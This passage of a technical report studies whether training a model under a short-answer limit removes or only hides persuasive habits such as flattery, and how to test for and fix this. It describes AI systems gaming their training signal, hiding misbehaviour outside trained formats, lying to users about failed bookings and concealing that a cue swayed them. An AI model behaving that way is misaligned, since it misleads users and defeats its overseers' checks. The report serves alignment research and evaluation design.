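Flattery triples between the first and last rows even in the model that has lost most of the habit, because longer answers have more room for it. Comparing that model with the starting model at each length corrects for this, and shows that training cut flattery by nine tenths throughout. With partial carry-over, the reduction shrinks the more the format differs from the one used in training. In the last column, the reduction disappears as soon as the instruction changes, which suggests that the model holds back only when it sees the training wording or is limited to one sentence.

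Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a habit to show. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much opportunity each prompt gave for a coherent but harmful answer. After bad training, prompts with more opportunity produced more misaligned answers. A request to summarize a mathematical passage leaves little room for bad advice, so good behaviour there reveals little about the model. Similarly, a one-sentence answer leaves little room for flattery or padding, so their absence is weak evidence that the model has lost those habits.

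The comparison is most informative if only one thing changes at a time. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model receives the same prompts and rules with and without access to tools. The equivalent here would change the length instruction and keep the question, system prompt and stated purpose fixed. Another version could keep the answers short but reword the instruction, to test whether the model responds to the wording or to the length.

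Even a low, steady rate shows only that the habit is gone from the formats tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models passed every chat-like test but still misbehaved elsewhere. Averages can also hide problems with particular questions. In the insecure-code experiments, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of bad data, but the models gave more misaligned answers to one question at a middling share than at a higher one.

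A test that counts a single habit can also miss a new one that replaces it. Williams and colleagues studied a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings. When they screened harmful conversations out of its training, it instead learned to talk users out of making the booking, so a test that counted only lies would have shown that the screening worked.

### Measuring how easily the habit returns

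If a habit is hidden, a little new training might bring it back faster than a model that never had it would learn it. To test this, a developer could fine-tune the format-limited model on small batches of flattering answers and record how many it takes before flattery becomes common. The control would be an earlier version of the same model, saved before it acquired the habit. If the format-limited model needs 50 examples and the control needs 500, part of the habit has probably survived.

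No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for persuasive habits. Askin and colleagues provide a related result from a small model they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two coherent answers, A and B. After pretraining on a mixture of both, the model learned to give A everywhere. The researchers then trained it to give B in one narrow setting and measured how far the change spread.

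On the hardest task, answer B spread to other domains at a rate of about 7% when it had made up 32.5% of the pretraining data, and about 15% when it had made up all of it. The earlier exposure still had an effect, even though the model had since learned to give answer A in every setting. But on the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the pretraining data. The experiment measured how far the old behaviour spread, not how fast it returned, and neither answer had a meaning that could make it persuasive.

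Quick relearning alone is weak evidence that a habit was hidden rather than removed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned again after researchers had repaired it, but further training could also misalign a model that had never been misaligned. Any capable chat model can flatter on request, so it may need few examples to start flattering by default, which is why the test needs a control.

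Slow relearning also doesn't prove that a habit was removed. Retraining on a small batch of examples might fail to bring the habit back, yet it might still return when a user words a request in a certain way, as the word-by-word spelling check did when the researchers asked a model to think step by step.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements could reveal a hidden habit before it appears in any answer. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after bad training, then strengthened or weakened the most promising ones to see which affected behaviour. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, had the greatest influence on misalignment.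 The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, too little for the behaviour test to find any misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code did misbehave when asked to answer as Python strings. The two experiments used different mixtures, so they don't show that the feature detects hidden behaviour, but they suggest that the internal change mattered even when ordinary questions revealed no misbehaviour.

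Some evidence suggests that similar measurements could apply to persuasion. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that bad training strengthened features related to manipulation in every model it examined. However, those features respond to manipulation strategies in text, so they may activate when a model detects manipulation as well as when it manipulates. A developer would need to strengthen and weaken such a feature to find out whether it affects how the model writes.

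Comparing a model's internal changes on prompts with the format limit to those on free-form prompts can help show whether training removed a habit or hid it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison after narrow training on bad examples and found that the changes on training and test prompts overlapped moderately to strongly. If training under a one-sentence limit weakened a feature that drives flattery equally in both formats, that would be evidence that the habit was removed. If the feature weakened only on prompts with the limit, the habit would probably be hidden.

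Finding no internal sign of a habit is weaker evidence than finding a clear one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Updating only a small set of added weights activated an internal direction associated with a misaligned character, but updating all the weights on the same data did not. The fully updated models could still be broadly misaligned, so a developer who monitored only that direction could have missed the problem.

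Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than a developer looking for persuasive habits would have. They knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could easily identify it, and the two models they compared differed only by some brief training. Full post-training changes a model much more, and graders may not recognize subtle persuasion. Without a reliable way to label persuasive answers, a developer can't tell which internal features produce them.

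## Testing a format-trained model in free-form use

A developer testing a format-trained model first has to decide whether to count attempts at persuasion, which appear in the model's text, or measure successful persuasion, which can be seen only in what readers believe afterwards. Praise for the homeowner's foresight is an attempt even if the homeowner ignores it, while an invented 40 per cent saving in an otherwise sober answer may persuade the homeowner without looking like an attempt.

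### Counting attempts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a benchmark that measures whether models try to persuade. It defines an attempt as content that apparently aims to form, strengthen or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or plans, whether or not it works. The benchmark has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories ranging from harmless facts to incitement of serious crimes. One language model plays a user who doubts the claim, and the tested model replies for three rounds. Another language model labels whether each reply is an attempt, and a separate check identifies refusals.

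Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the automatic labels matched their majority view 84% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance on harmless facts, perhaps because explaining a fact looks much like arguing for it. A judge of household advice would face the same difficulty. Yes-or-no labels worked far better than grades. When the researchers told GPT-4o how hard to persuade, the judge identified the intended level 86% of the time on a two-level scale and 2% of the time on a 100-level scale. Five judges' estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65% for the same conversations, so a developer should use the same judge for every model in a comparison.

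In its original form, APE would miss most persuasive habits because its prompt tells the model to persuade. It measures compliance, and a model could refuse every such instruction and still flatter people who ask about heat pumps. Compliance also varies widely between recent models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports attempt rates below 10% on the most harmful topics for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time. Cutting two sentences from the prompt lowered Gemini's rate to 75%, and raising its reasoning setting lowered it to about 25%.

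Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed the instruction to persuade and kept the rest of the benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 persuasive arguments for harmless claims, after excluding deliberately deceptive ones. The table shows how often the model then argued for a claim the simulated user doubted.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
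|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Politically controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Clearly harmful | 0% | 4% |

Attempts also became more common for harmless facts, rising from 25% to 33%. With 100 claims in each category, that rise could be chance, but the rise for conspiracy theories is far too large to be. Chang and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a direction associated with a trait, such as sycophancy, to the model's internal activity while it writes. Steering changed attempt rates only slightly, and often lowered them.

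The result bears on carry-over more directly than most because the trained behaviour was persuasion. After training on single arguments about harmless subjects, the model tried to persuade more often in conversations about other subjects. However, Chang and colleagues taught a habit rather than suppressing one, and they trained one model with one random seed. They also counted only arguments in favour of the claim, so if the trained model argued more forcefully against a conspiracy theory, the benchmark recorded no attempt. A test of advice should count pressure in both directions, since a model could push the homeowner towards a heat pump or away from one.

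### Measuring success

A model that uses manipulative techniques more often doesn't necessarily change more minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In one condition, a hidden prompt told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, the prompt gave the model a side to argue for but did not ask for these techniques. In conversations about public policy, the techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views or signed a petition. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, though this is only a correlation.

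Training also affects persuasive success unevenly. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured the attitudes of 835 Americans before and after they read short texts on ten political issues. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on conspiracy texts, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned one version on persuasive arguments and gave another version additional training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. This last stage used preference optimization, which is closer to RLHF than imitation is.

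Average attitude change was 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after training on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference optimization. The first increase was 0.30 standard deviations and the second 0.03. Dalmiere and colleagues caution that the second result doesn't prove that preference optimization has no effect. The group averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.06 for its contribution, so it could have added up to about three quarters of what the persuasive arguments added. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as those arguments, which left less for the model to learn. GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than neutral texts did, so either GPT-4 argued weakly or the test was not very sensitive. The study was not preregistered and, like Chang and colleagues' study, had no format limit.

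Developers can easily count attempts to persuade, so these counts suit the main comparison across models and formats. A smaller study with human readers can then check the models that matter most. It should measure how often readers accept wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues did with their false positive rate, because persuading someone of a correct answer does no harm in itself.

### Why closed questions are a poor substitute

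Multiple-choice questions are even easier to score, since a program can do it without a judge, but the same model may answer differently in free-form writing. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the 62 statements of a popular political questionnaire. In one version, the models chose from fixed options, and in the other they wrote a piece, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in prose. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

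The experiment shows that a closed format can change which side a model takes as well as how it argues, although both models are now obsolete and political opinions are not persuasive habits. When the researchers only rephrased the question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements in multiple choice and 13 in prose. Open answers were somewhat more stable, but a test with a single phrasing could still mislead.

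*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), summarizes researchers' disagreement about how closed formats distort results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices look close to random once corrected for the order and labels of the options, which suggests that raw closed answers contain little real opinion. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings become stronger when the fixed options are removed. Moore and colleagues found answers fairly consistent between closed and open formats. In another comparison, a model's questionnaire answers barely correlated with its written responses to situations (0.04, from a sample of 14).

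Didenko and colleagues chose closed questions for their benchmark and report that model rankings stayed much the same when the role, topic, language or sampling temperature changed, even though absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Closed questions may therefore be enough to rank models by which side they tend to favour. But such questions can't measure writing habits, and in the UltraFeedback experiment they didn't detect the fall in quiz accuracy under the length penalty.

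### Building the comparison

The comparison needs four conditions:

- the starting model with no instruction about length;
- the starting model told to be brief;
- a model trained under the format limit;
- a copy trained in the same way without the limit.

Prompting the starting model to be brief shows how much a short format reduces persuasion without any training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in conversations about British policy issues, where AI systems normally wrote about 294 words per message. When the researchers used the prompt to hold messages to about 51 words and delayed each reply to match human writing speed, the systems' effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 percentage points. The systems were still as persuasive as a group of elite debaters who had practised against the AI and who moved attitudes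 by 9.7 points more than a neutral chat did, so roughly 70% of the effect remained. A developer who saw a similar drop after training might attribute it to the training when the short format had caused it. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the effect of brevity alone may be smaller.

The copy trained without the format limit should have the same data, reward and number of steps as the limited model, so that comparing the two separates the effect of the limit from that of the approval signal.

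All of these models should answer the same new questions in several formats. If training asked for answers under 100 words, the developer could test that request, a 250-word limit, no instruction, and a request for a detailed answer. If training instead penalized length on ordinary questions, the bare question is the trained format. The request for detail then becomes the important test, because a similar request brought back the word-by-word spelling check after mathematics training. Each format needs several wordings because of the instability that Röttger and colleagues found.

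The questions should resemble those of real users. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques when simulated participants replaced people, so a test with simulated users may exaggerate a habit. The developer should also score answers that the trained models write themselves, because the theorem on audit sets shows that a fixed set of answers can't reliably reveal what training has done.

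Finally, the developer should count each habit both per answer and per 100 words. The rate per answer shows how likely a reader is to encounter the habit. The rate per 100 words corrects for length, which matters because persuasion and length are hard to separate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model for different persuasive styles greatly changes how much it writes.

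### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on human approval, using only prompts with an instruction to answer in fewer than 100 words. The table shows the share of answers that praise the user.

| Model | Fewer than 100 words | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 40% |
| Trained under the limit | 6% | 34% |
| Trained without the limit | 38% | 52% |

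Training under the limit cut praise by 24 points in the trained format and by 6 points in free form. The carry-over is therefore

(40 − 34) / (30 − 6) = 6/24 = 25%

A developer who had not told the starting model to be brief might have compared 40% with 6% and credited training with the whole 34-point fall, although the instruction alone accounts for 10 of those points.

Measuring carry-over in percentage points can be misleading when a habit starts at different rates in the two formats. Here, training removed 80% of the praise in short answers and 15% in free-form answers. If it had removed 80% in both, the free-form rate would have fallen to 8%, and the carry-over would have been 32/24, or 133%. The developer should also report the proportional changes.

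The limit looks more useful in light of the table's last row, which shows that the same training without the limit raised free-form praise from 40% to 52%. The limited model ended at 34%, 18 points lower. Only 6 of those points are a drop from the starting rate, and the other 12 are an increase that the limit prevented.

Length complicates this result. Suppose each answer with praise contains one compliment, and free-form answers average 400 words before training and 340 words after training under the limit. The model then produces 0.1 compliments per 100 words both before and after training. For padding, which accumulates as an answer grows, an unchanged rate per word would suggest that the shorter length explains the whole improvement. But praise usually comes once, at the start, so its rate per answer is more informative.

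### How many answers the test needs

The 6-point difference in free form is much harder to detect than the 24-point difference in the trained format. For two groups of independent answers, the standard estimate of the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For rates of 40% and 34%,

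n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,010

For rates of 30% and 6%, the same formula gives about 36 answers per model. With 100 answers from each model in each format, a developer would almost certainly detect the fall in the trained format but would have only about a 14% chance of finding a significant fall in free form. A developer who found none would naturally conclude that training had only hidden the habit, even though a quarter of the change had carried over to free form.

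Kowal and colleagues make a similar criticism of Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google said it had seen no evidence that the model's greater tendency to manipulate made it more effective. Yet on one measure, the odds that participants changed their minds were more than double those for the previous model, and the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the increase was real.

Even with 1,010 answers per model, the estimate of carry-over is imprecise. In the worked example, the 95% interval around the 25% estimate would run from about 7% to 43%. Halving its width would take about four times as many answers.

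The calculation assumes that every answer is independent. If the developer samples several answers to each question, those answers will tend to resemble one another, and each adds less information. Didenko and colleagues describe the usual correction, which multiplies the required number by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so each model needs about 3,030 answers to 606 questions. New questions are usually a better use of the budget than more samples. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

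Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions the developer needs. Some questions tend to draw praise from any model, and comparing the two answers to each question cancels much of that variation. If the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, about 500 questions are enough to detect the 6-point difference. The analysis then has to use the difference between the models on each question instead of treating all the answers as independent.

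### Interpreting the results

Changes in the table below are relative to the starting model under the same instruction. The third column covers the other persuasive habits and the share of wrong answers that readers accept.

| Habit in the trained format | Habit in free form | Other habits and wrong answers accepted | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by a similar proportion | No rise | Removed |
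| Falls | Falls less, and least in the formats furthest from training | No rise | Partly removed, partly hidden |
| Falls | Unchanged, and similar to the copy trained without the limit | No rise | Hidden |
| Falls | Unchanged, but below the copy trained without the limit | No rise | Existing habit hidden, further growth prevented |
| Falls | Rises as much as in the copy trained without the limit | No rise | Hidden, while training strengthened it elsewhere |
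| Falls | Falls or stays the same | Rise in either format | Replaced, at least in part |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No rise | Not affected by training |

The last row can look like a success. If the starting model praises users in 30% of short answers and 40% of free-form ones, and training changes neither rate, the trained model still appears better behaved in short answers, the format it was trained on, than in free-form ones.

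The categories can also overlap. A model might flatter half as much in every format but express more certainty in short answers, which would be both partial removal and replacement. If a habit appears to have been removed, a relearning test can provide separate evidence of whether it was.

### Common errors

A length-sensitive judge can create a false difference between formats. Suppose 20% of answers in both formats contain flattery, and the judge catches 90% of it. The judge also wrongly reports flattery in 2% of clean short answers and 12% of clean long ones, perhaps because long answers contain more friendly phrases that it can mistake for flattery. It will then report flattery in 19.6% of short answers and 27.6% of long ones. This false gap of 8 points is larger than the real difference in the worked example. Comparing models within one format cancels some of the error, but not if training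 has made one model's free-form answers shorter.

To check for this bias, people should label a sample of answers from each format, and the developer should compare the judge's errors on short answers with its errors on long ones. Akbulut and colleagues validated their judge on 499 model replies using 5,401 human labels, mostly from crowd-workers. They applied it only to conversations about public policy, because they had checked its accuracy only there. Developers should be equally cautious about using a judge validated on one-sentence answers to assess full pages. Length has less room to bias the judge if the developer asks whether a specific habit is present, and in which sentence, than if the developer asks how persuasive the whole answer is.

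Another common error is to rely on one training run, because even a thousand answers from it don't show how the next run would turn out. If the rate of praise varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 6-point difference between the two training methods takes about 11 runs of each, even with unlimited answers from every run. Feng and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 19 points for honest admissions of failure in one small model. With that much variation, detecting the same difference would take more than 150 runs of each method. Few developers could do that many, so they may have to reduce the variation first or look only for large effects. Comparing a trained model with the starting model takes about half as many runs, because the starting model doesn't vary.

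Another habit may have replaced the suppressed one, so a test for flattery should also cover unearned confidence, padding, one-sided argument and fabricated evidence. To check for unearned confidence, the developer can compare how sure the answers sound with how often they are right. Testing five habits in four formats makes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The developer should therefore decide beforehand which comparison matters most and treat unexpected changes in the others as reasons for a second test on new questions.

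## Making the suppression hold in free-form use

When tests show that a persuasive habit persists outside the trained format, the developer can retrain the model or keep the format limit after release. Nobody appears to have tried either on a persuasive habit that a format limit had suppressed, so the evidence comes from experiments on accuracy, misalignment and agreement with users' mistakes.

### Training on mixed formats

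The most direct remedy is to add free-form answers to the training and have people grade those too. The model can then lose reward for flattery in these answers. But graders will again read the persuasive prose that the format limit was meant to keep from them. If it persuades them to grade too generously, training will strengthen the habit.

A small bias among graders is enough to cause this. Suppose the starting model flatters the homeowner in 40% of its free-form answers, and 60% of graders prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one. A reward model that predicts this split scores the flattering answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share of flattering answers rises from 40% to 97%. If 60% of graders prefer the plain answer, the share falls to about 1%. Whether free-form grading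 helps therefore depends mainly on which answer most graders prefer.

The free-form part of training should therefore be small enough to grade carefully. The developer could use questions with known answers, give graders more time, or have a second model argue the other side, which helped human judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. A small part may be enough. Wang and colleagues needed little good data to reverse GPT-4o's emergent misalignment, although they had only recently misaligned the model. Graders also need to apply the same standard to both formats, or training will reward the model for telling the two apart.

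Training on mixed formats helps if the format limits only hid a persuasive habit, but it does little if the model replaced that habit with another. The same reward model would also reward the new habit in long answers.

### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

A developer can also sample answers with an instruction in the prompt, then delete the instruction before training on the answers. If the instruction was "answer in one sentence", the model learns to answer questions briefly without it, as in the window-shifting experiments. This training covers the kind of prompts people will write, but it makes the model terse by default.

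An instruction about tone avoids this drawback. The developer could ask the model for full-length answers that don't praise the user and that state what might change the advice, discard any that don't meet these requirements, and train the model to give the rest when it sees the question without the instruction. Graders never have to choose between a plain answer and a seductive one, though someone still has to check the sampled answers for accuracy.

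Azarbal and colleagues took this idea further with a method called recontextualization. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the developer samples answers under prompts that discourage a behaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with prompts that permit it. The model learns to behave well even when the instructions allow it to misbehave. For the heat-pump question, training could pair an honest answer with a request to make the purchase sound as attractive as possible, which is the kind of request most likely to bring a hidden habit back.

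Recontextualization could also teach the model to ignore legitimate requests, such as one for an advertisement. Mismatched length requests had a similar effect in the window-shifting experiments. A developer using the method should therefore contradict only requests that invite dishonesty and keep length requests matched to the answers.

### Inoculation prompting

Recontextualization pairs good answers with a permissive prompt, while inoculation prompting pairs bad answers with a prompt that requests them. For example, a developer who has to train on free-form answers that graders rewarded for flattery can add "flatter the user" to the training prompts and leave it out after release. The instruction makes those answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its default behavior less.

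Inoculation often works when nothing in the prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer between a pair of markers. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten models trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers once the prompt was removed.

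Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also revived the persona, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the model. So did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect. The wording clearly matters, but two examples are too few to show how to choose it.

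In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that described this behaviour. They trained one version on GPT-4.1's own answers and another on Qwen3-32B's, then asked both general questions unrelated to trivia. Under the exact training prompt, the first version gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. The first version gave no misaligned answers under a harmless prompt with similar wording, or under one that asked for right answers.

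Training on a model's own answers changes the model less, because those answers are already likely under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found in two other models that misalignment under the training prompt rose as the training answers became less likely for the model. But training on a model's own answers isn't a dependable fix, since it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially and Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

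Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also helped. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that another model wrote without reasoning, 18.4% of its answers under the training prompt were misaligned. When the other model reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning, the figure was 3.1%. When the researchers deleted that reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, the figure was 6.3%, so the content of the reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

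These results fit a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. The models learned from their own answers, reasoned throughout, and were tested without the inoculation prompt.

For persuasion, the main worry is that opposite prompts could trigger the habit. People write "don't flatter me" or "be honest", and a model inoculated with "flatter the user" might respond to the shared words by flattering them. Inoculation can keep a habit out of most answers, but it tends to hide the habit more than remove it.

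### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt. The developer then adds a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and fine-tunes the model to give its original answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the clean one.

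BCT and ACT both made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, with little or no loss of accuracy. BCT protected Gemini better against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, but it also led to more needless refusals. After BCT, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After ACT, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%.

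BCT needs full-length targets, such as the plain answers sampled with an instruction about tone. The well-behaved short answers can't serve as targets, because training the model to give its one-sentence answer to the bare question would make it terse. Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as a kind of recontextualization.

Another option is to match how often a habit occurs and leave the wording free. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to each version of a prompt and give each answer to the altered version a reward of

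−(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, p is the habit's rate on the altered prompt, and p_ref is its rate on the reference prompt. In the worked example of the previous section, the model trained under the limit praised users in 6% of short answers and 34% of free-form ones. With short answers as the reference, a free-form answer with praise would earn −0.28 × 0.66 ≈ −0.18 and one without praise about +0.10. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge.

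Imran and colleagues suggest using the method across formats, but they tested it only on misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. A developer who adopts it for a format limit should choose carefully which habit to match. Short answers contain fewer qualifications, so matching that rate in long answers would make them just as overconfident.

They also found that after BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B were less likely to mention a cue when it still swayed them. Rate matching largely avoided this side effect, and it reduced the models' susceptibility to types of cue absent from training at least as much as BCT did. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it required 256 sampled answers per question. In advice, BCT could similarly teach a model to stop praising the homeowner's idea while still endorsing it.

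A model can behave consistently and still be sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One method answers each prompt three times, once in ordinary text, once with step-by-step reasoning, and once in JSON, a structured data format. It keeps an example only if the ordinary answer agrees with at least one of the others. This reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12 to 42% of runs. These figures don't measure how large the changes were.

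Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress behaviour that varies with the prompt and reinforce behaviour that is stable. A habit hidden by a format limit varies with the prompt, so consistency training may suppress it. But forcing two formats to agree could also make the short answers more flattering instead of making the long ones less so. The developer therefore has to use the format with the better behaviour as the reference, and remove bad examples from it first. Irpan and colleagues removed them by keeping only prompts that their models already handled well.

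Consistency training can also remove some of the misalignment that remains after inoculation. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained three inoculated models to give their normal answers even with the inoculation prompt restored. Misalignment under that prompt fell to near zero, and prompts with similar or indirect wording also lost most of their effect. However, each measurement used five answers to each of eight questions, and even 40 answers with no misalignment are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

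The same training can make other behavior worse. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training on jailbreaks, by contrast, cut a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42 but left the jailbreak rate at about 50%. These results suggest that it is hard to predict which other habits consistency training will change.

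### Keeping the limit after release

If retraining is impractical, the developer can keep long answers from readers. But asking the model directly for the limited format may reduce its accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, using six open models and three kinds of reasoning task. Accuracy was significantly lower with the required format in 72 of 144 comparisons and higher in four. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and enforcing it with software added little to the loss.

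Letting the model write freely first and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Compared with asking for the format directly, this two-pass method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also helped with writing. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX directly lowered its writing score by 6.8 points, compared with 0.5 when it wrote freely first. The method requires a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason privately before answering gave a larger average gain in accuracy, 9.2 points, but lowered accuracy in 11 comparisons and did not reliably help with writing.

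*The Format Tax* didn't test length caps, but its results suggest that a severe cap would make answers less accurate. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the answer's length most. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when they were asked for a format but no software enforced it. With models like these, a single request for a short answer may be enough.

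Using two passes limits what readers see but doesn't change the model. For the homeowner, the second pass might delete the compliment and the six bold headings but keep the claim that a heat pump will lower the bills. It might also delete the warning about electricity prices, so its instructions should specify which qualifications to keep. A short format also leaves much of the persuasive effect intact, as it did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Anyone who uses the model without the second pass still sees the original habit, and people who need a detailed answer get only a short one.

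### Imitation or preferences

For each kind of retraining, narrow data might favour one training method over another. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two methods that learn from preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses answers labelled good or bad. The researchers trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. Some patterns resembled a severe format limit, such as correct answers that used only three different words.

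The preference methods were more accurate in mathematics. SFT did better on most of the document question-answering tests, typically scoring 40 to 48% compared with 30 to 34%. Raising the share of narrow examples to 90% sharply reduced accuracy when every preferred answer in those examples was "no answer", but made little difference when the correct answers to mathematics problems were all between 1 and 5. Irpan and colleagues also found that no method was consistently best. In their sycophancy tests, DPO was extremely effective on the smallest model but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

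Advice about a heat pump is closer to answering questions about a document than to arithmetic, which slightly favours SFT, but Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy, not persuasion. The choice may depend more on what data the developer can produce. SFT needs examples that are good in every respect, including tone. Preference methods can use two answers of equal length and accuracy that differ only in flattery, which makes it clearer what the model should stop doing.

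### From test result to remedy

The remedies below follow from the patterns in the previous section. After applying any of them, the developer should repeat the full comparison, including the formats that looked good before.

| Test result | Remedy to try first | Main thing to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Habit falls in every format and no other habit grows | None | Requests for detail or enthusiasm |
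| Habit falls only in the trained format | Carefully graded free-form answers, or full-length answers sampled with an instruction about tone | Whether graders favour flattery in long answers |
| Habit returns only after certain requests | Recontextualization or consistency training on those requests | Whether the model still follows legitimate requests |
| Another habit grows | A corrected reward model or better-informed graders, before any new format | All persuasive habits, and wrong answers that readers accept |
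| Habit changes in neither format | Pairs of answers that differ only in that habit | Whether the change reaches free-form answers |
| Habit persists and retraining is impractical | Free writing followed by a short version | Whether important qualifications survive |
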